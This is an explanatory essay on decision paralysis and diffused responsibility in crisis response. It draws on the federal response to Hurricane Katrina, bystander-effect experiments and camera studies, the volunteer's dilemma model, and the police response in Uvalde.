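# Decision paralysis and diffused responsibility in past crisis responses

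## How a crisis decision is made and where it can stall

Decision paralysis happens when people know of a danger but fail to decide in time, although someone has the means to act. It often accompanies diffused responsibility, where several people or bodies could act and each can reasonably expect another to do so. Both occur in floods, epidemics, financial crises and wars, including in institutions with large staffs, detailed plans and plenty of warning.

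One small example comes from Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. That evening Marty Bahamonde, an official of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), saw from a Coast Guard helicopter that most of New Orleans was under water and that the levee at the 17th Street Canal had broken. He telephoned the head of FEMA at about 7 p.m. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a report by a select committee of the US House of Representatives, found that the White House did not consider the breach confirmed until 11 hours later. According to the committee's log, a written version of Bahamonde's report did not reach White House staff until 12:02 a.m. It gave the breach's length (a quarter of a mile) and its distance from the lake (about 200 yards), but the staff did not rely on it for another six hours. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, later explained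 that "this was just Marty's observation", that the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed a breach, and that water running over a levee is hard to tell from water running through it.

### Five steps from warning to action

A crisis decision has to pass through five steps, and it can stall at any of them:

1. Arrival: a warning arrives.
2. Acceptance: someone accepts it as true.
3. Ownership: someone owns the decision.
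4. Approval: everyone whose consent the rules require gives it.
5. Action: the action starts.

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed a similar sequence for a lone bystander. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarizes it, the bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, decide what to do and then do it. Institutions can also stall because the person who notices the event is rarely the one who can act on it, and acting often requires permission.

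When a warning stalls on arrival, someone low in the organization knows about the problem but the people at the top do not. Van der Heijden and Kuipers (2026), in *Overlooking the obvious?*, trace this to ordinary features of a ministry: officials attend to their formal targets, specialists see only their own part, and each layer of the hierarchy tones down what it passes up. Timetables can also delay information. A Senate committee's chapter on Katrina, *Lack of Situational Awareness*, describes a 5 p.m. situation report whose contents were at least five hours old, because FEMA's contribution was due three hours before publication and FEMA's internal deadline was two hours before that.

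A decision can also stall at acceptance, when people have received the warning but are discussing its quality, calling it "unconfirmed" or "conflicting". One sign of trouble is that they demand more proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones. On the night of the Bahamonde report, the director of the Department of Homeland Security's operations center took comfort from television pictures of people drinking beer in the streets of New Orleans, while his center hesitated to rely on alarming news reports.

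A decision owner is a person or body with both the duty to decide and the legal power to make the decision take effect. When one office has the duty and another has the power, or several offices each have part of both, the decision stalls because it has no owner. Everyone is well informed and attends the meetings, and people send messages "for awareness" without asking anyone to act.

A decision can also stall when someone owns it and wants to act but still does not choose. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* (Power and Alison, 2019) describes decision inertia as continued deliberation among bad options after further thought has stopped adding information. People keep cycling between assessing the situation, listing options and weighing them until the chance to act has gone. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire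 and ambulance commanders, each with at least 15 years' service, about a hard decision of their own. The commanders described wanting both to save lives and to prevent harm, and imagining the bad consequences of deploying and of holding back. Unlike someone avoiding a choice, an inert commander is working hard to make one. The study cannot show how common the pattern is, because the commanders were volunteers from one region who picked their own incidents, and the researchers deliberately did not count how often each theme came up. An earlier exercise, which simulated an airliner crashing over a city, hints at the conditions for inertia. It set in when goals were unclear, several teams had to work together and nobody had set a deadline.

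A decision can stall at the approval step, leaving a finished plan that nobody has permission to carry out. A sign-off is an approval that someone must obtain before an action may begin, and each additional sign-off makes a stall more likely. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before an existing policy can change. Under a unanimity rule, any single member can block a decision. A group that practices consensus usually doesn't decide while any member objects, even if its formal rule is a majority vote.

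Aid may not move even after a decision is approved. In a pull system, responders send aid only when the affected party requests it, so a town too badly hit to send a request may get nothing. In a push system, they send aid before anyone asks. Planners can also shorten the whole decision chain with pre-delegated authority. Before a crisis, they give a named person the power to act under stated conditions, which settles both ownership and approval of the decision.

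Blame avoidance can delay any of the steps. It means choosing the option that is easiest to defend afterwards over the one expected to work best. It is hard to see from outside, because an official who fears blame may ask for the same extra confirmation as one who is being careful.

### Paralysis and its look-alikes

Much inaction has causes other than decision paralysis. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) sorts inaction into five types: calculated (officials judge it better not to act, or not yet), ideological (they believe government should stay out), imposed (powerful actors would block action), reluctant (government lacks the tools or money) and inadvertent (nobody with authority sees the problem). Paralysis overlaps mainly with the imposed and inadvertent types.

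The simplest reason for inaction is lack of means. An agency without boats cannot send any, and if nobody within reach has one, there was no decision to miss. McConnell and 't Hart also include red tape here, as a barrier to feasibility. When judging a delay, however, waiting for signatures counts as paralysis, because somebody usually has the power to waive them, while nobody can produce a boat in an hour.

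A government can also deliberately choose not to act. If it weighs an intervention and rejects it, it has made a decision in time, though perhaps a wrong or even shameful one. Such a choice should leave evidence, including a discussion of the options, a reason, and someone prepared to defend it, but that evidence can mislead. McConnell and 't Hart warn that the motives behind inaction are open to dispute, and van der Heijden and Kuipers add that officials who deliberately ignore a problem often do so based on information their organization has already filtered. Officials who decided to stay out may also prefer to claim afterwards that they were confused.

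An institution counts as "knowing of the danger" if a member of its own staff had grounds for alarm, even if the warning stalled on its way up the hierarchy. Such a case falls under paralysis because the institution had the knowledge and failed to use it. If no one had grounds for alarm, the failure was one of detection.

The last look-alike, reasonable waiting for information, is the hardest to separate, because from outside it looks exactly like a stall at acceptance.

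### When waiting pays

Waiting is worthwhile only while the expected value of the next piece of information exceeds the harm done during the wait. Information has value here only if it could change what the decision owner does.

Suppose a mayor hears that a dam above the town may be failing, and puts the chance at 40 percent. Evacuating would cause 10 units of harm, counting road accidents, lost work and the moving of hospital patients. A flood that catches everyone at home would cause 100. If she had to choose at once she would evacuate, since 10 is less than 40 percent of 100. But a crew can find out within an hour whether the dam is failing. There is a 60 percent chance that they find it sound and spare the town a needless evacuation, so the inspection avoids 6 units of harm on average. If the dam is failing, leaving an hour later adds 5 units of harm, which is 2 on average, so she should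 wait for the crew.

Small changes in the facts reverse the answer:

| Chance that the dam is failing | Added harm from an hour's delay, if it is | Average saving from the inspection | Average harm from the wait | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 6 | 2 | Wait |
| 40% | 30 (the only road floods early) | 6 | 12 | Evacuate now |
| 80% (a second caller reports cracks) | 5 | 2 | 4 | Evacuate now |

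As the last row shows, confirming a warning becomes less useful as the warning becomes more credible, because the answer is less likely to be a surprise. The delay also becomes more dangerous. The common instinct to keep asking for one more source as the evidence mounts is therefore mistaken.

The mayor also has to make the comparison again each time she considers waiting. If fog stops the crew from seeing the dam, the hour already spent is no reason to spend another, and the next hour of delay may well do more harm than the last. She can also prepare while the crew is driving up the valley. Sending for buses then costs little and makes any later evacuation faster.

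No mayor will have such figures, but she can still ask which answer would change her plan and what the town loses while she waits for it. In the White House's account of Katrina, Rapuano told the House committee that confirmation "would not have changed anything we would have done", since nobody could repair a levee overnight and search and rescue was already at full stretch. If that is right, the White House had no reason to wait for confirmation. The committee disagreed. Water that spills over a levee stops when the storm surge recedes, but water coming through a breach keeps rising until it is level with the lake. A breach therefore meant that many more people would have to leave, and the White House could have helped speed up their evacuation. On that view, the report was very useful, and checking it would have been easy because nine Coast Guard helicopters were operating over the city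 that evening.

Governments sometimes weigh the risks of acting on incomplete information before a crisis begins. The US National Response Plan of December 2004 had an annex for catastrophes. Its drafters expected that officials might have no credible picture of events for 24 to 48 hours or longer, so they directed that the response begin without a complete assessment of needs. They judged that in a catastrophe this was worth the risks, which the House committee identified as diverting supplies from places that need them more and wasting millions of dollars on duplicated effort.

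### How inquiries judge delay

Most of what we know about decision paralysis comes from official inquiries, which work backwards from the disaster. The House committee took the criteria in the government's own plan and asked when events had met them. The Senate committee listed the messages of August 29 almost minute by minute, marked those that had reached the operations center, and compared them with what officials did. Both committees also had to ask what an earlier decision would have achieved, which they could answer with less certainty. The House committee conceded that "we will never know" what a federal planning group would have done had it met before the storm, and the Senate committee made a similar admission about how poor information affected the overall response.

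A well-documented weakness of the method is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students half an hour of testimony about a city with a new drawbridge. A winter operator for the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood that the operator could prevent would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of such a flood was above 10 percent. (American courts call this comparison the Hand formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.) Of the 25 students who decided in advance, 24 percent wanted the operator. Of the 51 who heard essentially the same testimony after a flood, 57 percent held the city at fault for not having hired one. The judge warned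 half of this second group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference.

The participants were students judging alone, and a trial invites blame in a way that a planning hearing does not. The wider evidence is also more mixed than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures for the 1975 Baruch Fischhoff experiment that began this research. After a failed test of their own, Blank and colleagues (2026) concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is, according to a passage Rubin quotes on his blog. We therefore can't assume that hindsight has doubled the severity of every inquiry, or that a committee is immune because it has promised to be fair.

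The best protection against hindsight is evidence that dates from before the outcome. The message of 12:02 a.m. described a quarter-mile breach with water flowing freely into the city, and a reader can judge those words without knowing how the week ended. The same is true of criteria that planners wrote the year before. It is therefore safer to conclude that officials did not follow their own plan than that earlier buses would have emptied the city by Wednesday.

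The other weakness, which dated documents don't correct, is that people choose cases because they ended badly. Suppose an office receives 100 unconfirmed alarms and waits on all of them, and 95 are false. Inquiries will examine the other five, and each will find that the office ignored a true warning. Nobody will investigate the 95 times that waiting avoided a needless evacuation, or the times when a slow institution was lucky. Scholars also tend to choose cases that ended badly. Van der Heijden and Kuipers illustrate their account with two Dutch scandals, over childcare benefits and over earthquakes caused by gas extraction, both of which seriously harmed citizens. McConnell and 't Hart offer a partial remedy in the "possibility principle", which is to study inaction only where another course was realistically open. This excludes complaints that a government failed to do the impossible,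 but researchers would still have to study emergencies that went well to learn whether a long list of sign-offs or an unclear owner is more common in failures.

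## Bystander experiments and what cameras later showed

The bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, is the most studied form of diffused responsibility. Research on it began with a case that ended badly, and for decades it relied on emergencies that psychologists staged. Researchers have turned to street cameras only in the last fifteen years or so. The cameras record incidents whether or not anyone helps.

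Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in March 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 neighbors watched for more than half an hour and that none of them called the police during the attack. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked this story against the trial transcripts and other legal documents and found that they did not support it. Three eyewitnesses testified, and none had seen the stabbing. One had shouted at the attacker and scared him off, after which Genovese got up and walked out of sight. The final attack took place in a stairwell that no trial witness could see into, and residents have since said that neighbors did call the police. As Manning and colleagues stress, the results of the experiments that the story inspired do not depend on its being true.

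### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané reported the best-known experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each participant, a student at New York University, sat alone in a small room and joined a discussion of personal problems over an intercom. Only one microphone was live at a time, so nobody could hear how the others reacted. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and fell silent. Every voice but the participant's was a recording, and the researchers timed how long she took to leave her room and report the seizure. They mainly varied how many other people she thought were listening.

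| Other bystanders she believed were listening | Participants | Reported before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small (31 percent is four people out of 13), but chance alone would rarely produce such a steep decline. Participants who had not reported the seizure within three minutes after it ended never reported it.

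In a companion experiment of the same year, Latané and Darley asked male students to fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Three-quarters of those who sat alone reported the smoke within six minutes. Only one in ten reported it when they sat with two people who worked for the researchers and ignored the smoke. When all three people were real participants, someone reported it in three of the eight groups.

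If three people each had a 75 percent chance of raising the alarm, independently of one another, someone would raise it in 98 percent of groups. Instead, groups of three were about half as likely to raise it as a person alone.

The seizure victim was almost as likely to get help from a group of five as from a lone listener. If each of the five has a 31 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent, compared with 85 percent for a lone listener. But help from a group took longer. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, he had about a 50 percent chance of having received help from a lone listener and no chance of having received it from a group of five. After the first minute, his chances were high in every condition.

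### Why people hold back

Psychologists have proposed three main processes, and the two experiments help to separate them.

The seizure experiment isolates diffusion of responsibility because the participants could neither see nor hear one another, and so could not have been copying anyone's calm. A lone listener knows that any help must come from her. When four others are listening, she shares the duty and any later blame, and she can tell herself that somebody is already on the way. Many who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that these people were still torn and had not decided against helping, which sounds a lot like the decision inertia that Power and Alison later described in emergency commanders.

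The participants also said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, though the response rates suggest that it had. An inquiry that asks officials why they waited should therefore not expect them to cite the presence of other agencies, even where it influenced them.

In the smoke-filled room, a student who wasn't sure whether the smoke was dangerous could glance at his neighbors, who were just as unsure but kept a straight face while they glanced at him. Each could take the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. An institution where this happened would stall at acceptance, because the group would never agree that there was an emergency. Diffusion of responsibility would make it stall at ownership, because everyone may accept the danger and still leave it to someone else.

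People also fear embarrassment. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) presents a simple model of this fear. If each person watching has a 12 percent chance of disapproving when a bystander steps in, the chance that at least one disapproves is 32 percent (1 − 0.88³) with three people watching and 40 percent with four. A bystander who finds embarrassment twice as painful as approval is pleasant will act only if the chance of disapproval is below a third, so she steps in when three people are watching but not when four are. In this model, bystanders hold back in larger crowds because someone is more likely to disapprove, not because they leave the job to others.

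The data make it hard to tell which process contributes most to the bystander effect. Ng and Clifton compiled 42 studies and found that most had tested only two or three group sizes, too few to choose between the explanations. They give two reasons to doubt that diffusion of responsibility fully explains the effect. After some incidents, bystanders reported that they had not expected anyone else to intervene. The effect also appears when people are free to take a coupon from a limited supply, where nobody needs help and there is no responsibility to share.

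### Danger weakens the effect

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. People helped less when others were present than when they were alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). Roughly, if half of all people would help when alone, about 36 percent would help with others present. This effect is moderate and much smaller than the one in the seizure experiment.

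The effect also varied widely around the average. It was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were not strangers, when they were all men, and when they were real participants rather than assistants told to stay passive. Fischer and colleagues found no negative effect in certain dangerous emergencies. They attribute this to people recognizing dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, and to other bystanders being able to provide physical support. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who watched the 2020 police killing, cites the same analysis for a "reverse bystander effect", in which the presence of others makes people more likely to step in.

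In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50 percent of those sitting alone went to help her, against 6 percent of those sitting with another person. When he was a large brute, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. Another person's presence greatly reduced helping only when the situation was easy to dismiss.

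Newer work mostly fits this pattern. In the 42 studies that Ng and Clifton collected, a bystander effect is plausibly visible for donations, dropped objects, online requests and smoke in a room, but it isn't clear for falls, injuries, medical emergencies or crimes. Questionnaires give mixed results. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study of 1,558 people, those who imagined other witnesses felt slightly less responsible (5.14 against 5.45 on the rating scale) but were not significantly less willing to call the police or help the victim. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were more willing to call the police and to help the victim when they imagined being the only witness. These questionnaires measure what people expect to do, which may differ from what they would do on the street.

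### What the cameras recorded

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied how bystanders behaved in real conflicts, using footage from public cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators had instructions to record every conflict they noticed, from a heated argument to serious violence. From 1,225 clips, the researchers kept 219 that showed a conflict between at least two people, began before any police arrived and were clear enough to code. On average, 16 bystanders were present. Coders counted anyone who tried to calm the conflict, for instance by gesturing, standing between the parties, pulling an aggressor away or comforting a victim.

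At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of the conflicts, and on average nearly four did. The rate of intervention did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people regard central Cape Town as much less safe than the other two places. Help was more likely in bigger crowds. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone intervened by 1.1. If the odds are ten to one, for example, one more bystander makes them eleven to one, which raises the chance of help from about 91 to 92 percent.

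The camera findings are consistent with the bystander effect because the two concern different probabilities. Experiments mostly measure whether a given person helps, while the footage shows whether anyone does. If each person in a crowd of 16 independently has a 14 percent chance of stepping in, the victim has a 91 percent chance of getting help. A victim can therefore be more likely to get help in a larger crowd even if each person there is much less likely to step in. In the footage, fewer than one bystander in four intervened.

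Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to act in a bigger crowd. *The Helpful Bystander*, a separate study by Liebst, Philpot and colleagues of assaults filmed in Copenhagen, addresses that question. It reports that the number of people present helped to predict whether an individual stepped in, but social ties predicted it better. People intervened mostly when they knew someone in the fight. This complicates the comparison with the experiments, because Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original antagonists as a bystander, including friends. A friend of the victim has a stronger duty to help than one stranger among many.

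The 91 percent figure also depends on a generous definition of intervention, which counts even a calming gesture. But the footage had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who only shouted "calm down". Earlier estimates were lower, ranging from 11 percent in one set of police files to 74 percent in another, with observations of bar fights giving between 26 and 40 percent. The cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where many bystanders had probably been drinking. The study is also correlational, and larger crowds may have gathered around different kinds of fights. Still, if bystanders rarely intervened, these problems would be unlikely to produce a figure as high as 91 percent.

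In a later study of footage from the same three cities, Lindegaard and colleagues tracked aggression second by second. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene once the parties showed aggression than before. More severe aggression did not raise the likelihood further, and people stepped in about as readily for a punch as for a kick to someone on the ground. People seem to respond when a situation is unmistakable, and institutions seldom receive warnings that clear.

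### The volunteer's dilemma

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled the bystander's problem as a game, which *Let George Do It* calls "simple and elegant". Each of *n* people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everyone gains a benefit *b*. Each person who acts incurs a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Someone who is alone will therefore always act, but each person in a group would prefer that someone else did.

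Suppose that everyone holds back with the same probability *q*. Acting yields *b* − *c* for certain. Waiting yields *b* unless all the other *n* − 1 people also hold back, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). People will mix between acting and waiting only if both are worth the same, which requires

*q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, and therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, the results are:

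| People present | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 16 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 300 | 0.8% | 9.9% |

The last column rises because people adjust to one another. Whatever the group's size, each person waits only as long as the chance that all the *others* fail to help is exactly *c*/*b*. The victim's risk is *c*/*b* multiplied by the chance that this person also fails to help, which is close to 1 in a large group.

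For a crowd of 16, the game gives nearly the failure rate that Philpot and colleagues observed (9.1 percent). This match doesn't support the theory, because nobody has measured *c*/*b* in a street fight and a different value would have given a different rate. The trend is a better test, and the theory fails it because bigger crowds in the footage helped more often.

Laboratory results are similar. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. A model in which people choose somewhat randomly could explain this, because a little randomness makes a volunteer likely in a large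 group. If each of 50 people has a 5 percent chance of acting regardless of what they stand to gain or lose, at least one acts 92 percent of the time.

The smoke-filled room experiment is a difficult case because the group did worse than one person alone. But unlike the players in Diekmann's game, the students did not know that help was needed, so a crowd seems most dangerous when its members are still working out whether anything is wrong.

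### From crowds to organizations

In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) tested the game in a workplace. They hired more than 2,000 people on an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. After a first paid round, they asked each team for a volunteer to rate 30 more comments. If at least one member agreed, everyone on the team would receive a €0.90 bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

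About 93 percent of the workers could recall the team size, so they had not overlooked it. They also responded to incentives, volunteering more often when their pay depended only on their own work. But those who expected a colleague to volunteer were *more* likely to do so themselves, the opposite of the game's prediction. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus, team size did matter. People who believe in the work may therefore be less likely to leave it to others. The drawback is duplicated effort, since about 150 people in a team of 300 offered to do a job that needed only one.

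Anonymous workers on a website are still very different from a government in a crisis, most of all because any one of them could finish the task. Street crowds are safe for the same reason, since each newcomer might pull the fighters apart. In many organizations, only the decision owner can make an action take effect, so adding people to the meeting adds possible excuses for waiting without adding anyone who can act. Extra members also don't provide the same protection where no single member's effort is enough, as with the agencies that each expected another to act after Katrina or the states that waited for others to send troops to Rwanda.

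### The police response in Uvalde

The school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, shows that officials may be slow to act even though their rank, training and legal duty, which also set them apart from passers-by, should make them quicker. On May 24, 2022, a gunman entered Robb Elementary School at 11:33 a.m. and killed 19 children and two teachers. The first officers reached the classrooms within minutes, came under fire and fell back. Officers did not go in and kill him until 12:50 p.m., 77 minutes after he had entered. The Texas House committee that investigated the shooting counted 376 officers who responded.

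American police are trained to move towards an active shooter at once, even before a full team has assembled. In its 2024 review, the Justice Department said the most significant failure was that officers stopped treating the gunman as an active shooter. They instead treated him as a barricaded suspect, which calls for patience, and spent time looking for keys to a door that the House committee thought was probably unlocked.

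The school district's plan made its police chief, Pete Arredondo, the incident commander, and he was in the hallway. He later said that he had not considered himself the incident commander and had assumed that someone else had taken charge, while other officers assumed that he had. No one with higher rank or a larger force took over, so there was no effective incident commander, and each of the hundreds of armed people there could reasonably believe that the decision was someone else's.

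The Uvalde response also shows signs of the effect seen in the smoke-filled room experiment. The Justice Department found that some officers who arrived later saw no urgency about entering the classrooms and wrongly concluded that the gunman was dead or that Arredondo was inside with him. Uvalde is not a clean test of bystander theory, though, because the officers faced a man with a rifle, and fear of being shot would have slowed a small group too. Bad radio communication and false reports would also have caused delay even under a competent commander.

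Legal duty was hard to enforce afterward. In June 2024 a grand jury indicted Arredondo and another former school police officer, Adrian Gonzales, on charges of endangering children. Both pleaded not guilty. Gonzales's lawyers argued that prosecutors were blaming him for the failures of many people, and in January 2026 a jury acquitted him on all 29 counts.

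## Unclear ownership in the federal response to Hurricane Katrina

The people who might have taken command after Hurricane Katrina were spread across New Orleans, Baton Rouge, Washington and Colorado, whereas those at Uvalde were all in or around one school. Some of the people responding to Katrina also held titles that did not give them the power to issue orders.

The US government's National Response Plan should have prevented unclear ownership. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described the plan's purpose as avoiding confusion over roles and the chain of command. In the US, cities normally respond to a disaster first, then states, and they turn to the federal government once both are overwhelmed. But a catastrophe exceeds state and local resources almost immediately, as the Senate committee noted in its summary, *Hurricane Katrina*.

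By late Friday, August 26, 56 hours before landfall, there was plenty of warning that three-quarters of New Orleans was extremely likely to flood and that tens of thousands of people might die. The times below come from *A Failure of Initiative* and from *Military Operations*, the Senate committee's chapter on the armed forces.

| Hours from landfall (approximate) | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −56 | Fri, Aug 26, late evening | Forecasts point to a catastrophic flood in New Orleans |
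| −48 | Sat, Aug 27 | The National Weather Service predicts a category 4 or 5 strike on the city; President Bush declares an emergency in Louisiana |
| −14 | Sun, Aug 28, 5 p.m. | FEMA asks the Defense Department for transport |
| 0 | Mon, Aug 29, early morning | Katrina makes landfall |
| +4 | Mon, 11 a.m. | An emergency operations center hears that the 17th Street Canal levee has broken |
| +12 | Mon, 7 p.m. | The Pentagon orders two helicopters to Louisiana |
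| +24 | Tue, Aug 30, morning | Pentagon leaders tell commanders to prepare forces before FEMA asks |
| +24 to +36 | Tue | A FEMA official at the Superdome sees the water arriving and requests hundreds of buses |
| +36 | Tue evening | The Secretary of Homeland Security convenes the interagency group and names a principal federal official |
| +60 | Wed, Aug 31, 6 p.m. | Governor Blanco asks an army general to coordinate the evacuation of New Orleans |
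| +72 to +90 | Thu, Sep 1 | Buses and boats arrive in large numbers |
| +122 | Sat, Sep 3, 9 a.m. | Blanco declines a single military commander |
| +124 | Sat, 11 a.m. | Bush orders 7,200 active-duty ground troops to the region |
| +144 | Sun, Sep 4 | Active-duty strength in the region passes 10,000, up from 4,631 the day before |

### The Secretary's four powers

Under the plan, four early decisions belonged to the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff.

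| Power | Its purpose | When the House committee thought it was due | When Chertoff used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring an incident of national significance | Opens the way to the other three | Saturday, August 27 | Tuesday, August 30 |
| Convening the interagency incident management group | Senior officials from the major agencies plan several days ahead | Saturday or earlier | Tuesday, about 36 hours after landfall |
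| Naming a principal federal official | One person coordinates the federal effort across several states | Saturday | Tuesday evening |
| Invoking the catastrophic incident annex | Switches federal aid from a pull system to a push system | Before landfall, and on Monday evening at the latest | Never |

Chertoff was clearly responsible for these decisions, so his delay was not a case of diffused responsibility. He testified that he was not a hurricane expert and had little experience with disasters. Over the weekend, White House officials pressed his department's operations center to convene the interagency group, but the group did not meet until Tuesday.

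That delay probably mattered most for transport. The House committee thought that without it, the group might have placed buses and boats just outside the region before the storm. Instead, FEMA's teams began planning for them on Tuesday evening.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) replied that the annex was meant for disasters that come with little or no notice. Before a hurricane, DHS could position supplies in advance, and Louisiana had said it was satisfied with them. The committee answered that, under the annex, a catastrophe *may* come without warning but need not, and that the supplies were clearly not enough for a catastrophe. The committee's reading of the text is better, but its chapter on the military weakens the claim that invoking the annex would have solved the problem. That chapter of *A Failure of Initiative* concludes that the annex would have delayed active-duty forces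 even if Chertoff had invoked it, because its drafters assumed that state and local authorities would still be able to absorb federal help.

### Titles without powers

Chertoff chose Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, as principal federal official, though Brown had not taken the training that the plan required. Chertoff testified that he regarded Brown as his "battlefield commander". Brown was responsible for the whole Gulf Coast, but he could only coordinate, not commit federal money or direct other agencies. Those powers belonged to the federal coordinating officers, whom the President appoints under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster law. Each of these officers was normally responsible for a single state.

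Another Senate chapter, *Failures in National Response Plan*, notes that Chertoff's own department had written the plan. Yet the department apparently did not recognize the problem until almost two weeks after Chertoff replaced Brown with Thad Allen, a Coast Guard vice admiral. It then also made Allen the coordinating officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama, which gave him the power that his first post lacked. The confusion led Bill Carwile, the respected coordinating officer in Mississippi, to resign.

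The mismatch probably caused less delay in the first week than its fame suggests. Brown got the title only on Tuesday evening, and as head of FEMA he already had influence over the coordinating officers, who were FEMA staff. A more serious gap was that even a coordinating officer could not command the Defense Department. Only the President could give orders to every federal agency, so only he owned the response as a whole. Brown said he told Chertoff and a White House official on Monday evening that he could not get a unified command established, and that he asked the White House to take over on Tuesday. Nobody at the White House would confirm either account.

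### Waiting for a request

A pull system can fail even when the affected party asks for help. In Louisiana, state and local officials asked for specific supplies during conference calls, but FEMA staff assumed that written requests would follow and took no action. Each side could reasonably believe that the other had to act next.

In a push system, officials send supplies without waiting for a request, so storing supplies near a storm's path is not enough to create one. If the annex had been invoked, every federal official would have known at once to stop waiting. Because it was not invoked, each official had to decide alone whether to break with the usual procedure, and few had experience doing so because nobody had ever held a proper exercise of the annex.

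Some officials acted without waiting for formal requests. On August 30 Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency management director, was sending search and rescue teams to Mississippi on verbal requests. Two days later Florida's stocks of water and ice had run out, so he began buying more for the Mississippi coast. He wrote to Carwile early that morning that he wasn't sure he had a formal mission but would "continue until told to stop". Carwile replied the same morning that Fugate was doing the right thing and promised to sort out the paperwork. In Louisiana, FEMA hired more than 100 ambulances to move hospital patients and flew food to stranded people, although the state had requested neither.

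By the end of the week, such improvisation was widespread but uncoordinated. The government had seen its value in 1992, when FEMA sent supplies to the Hawaiian island of Kauai after Hurricane Iniki without waiting for local officials to ask. Federal auditors contrasted this with the slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida.

### The route to the Pentagon

The Defense Department also waited for requests, with one useful exception. On August 19, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave Northern Command, the military headquarters for North America, advance authority to send liaison officers to a disaster area and open bases to FEMA. Before that, a colonel explained, staff had to track Rumsfeld down for each approval, "whether he's in China or wherever". The liaison officers reached Louisiana before the storm, but the order did not cover helicopters or troops.

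For those, the official route was long:

1. The state asks FEMA's federal coordinating officer.
2. He asks the defense coordinating officer, usually a colonel working in the same field office.
3. The colonel passes the request to the military's joint task force for the disaster.
4. The task force sends it to Northern Command in Colorado.
5. Northern Command sends it to the executive secretariat of the Secretary of Defense.
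6. The secretariat sends it to the Joint Directorate of Military Support, an office of the Joint Staff in the Pentagon.
7. That office evaluates the request and recommends an answer, and the Secretary or his delegate decides.
8. If the answer is yes, the armed services provide forces to the task force, and the help travels back through the defense coordinating officer to the people who asked.

Officials checked at each stage whether the request was legal and whether the military could meet it. The Joint Staff office applied six criteria: legality; lethality (whether troops might use or face lethal force); risk to the troops; cost, including who would pay; appropriateness (whether the mission was in the department's interest); and readiness (whether the department could still do its main job).

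The first Katrina request that this office handled came from FEMA, so it skipped the first step. FEMA wanted two helicopters to help survey the damage. None of the six criteria looks difficult for this request, since surveying damage is not police work, nobody expected combat, FEMA could repay the cost, and two aircraft would hardly weaken the army. The request arrived at 5 p.m. on Sunday, but the office did not issue the order until 7 p.m. on Monday, 26 hours later. A brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, received the order early on Tuesday and had the helicopters in Baton Rouge by 1 p.m.

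The Senate committee found this approval too slow for the scale of the disaster. But it did not make the helicopters late, because they arrived on Tuesday, the day FEMA had asked for them to start work.

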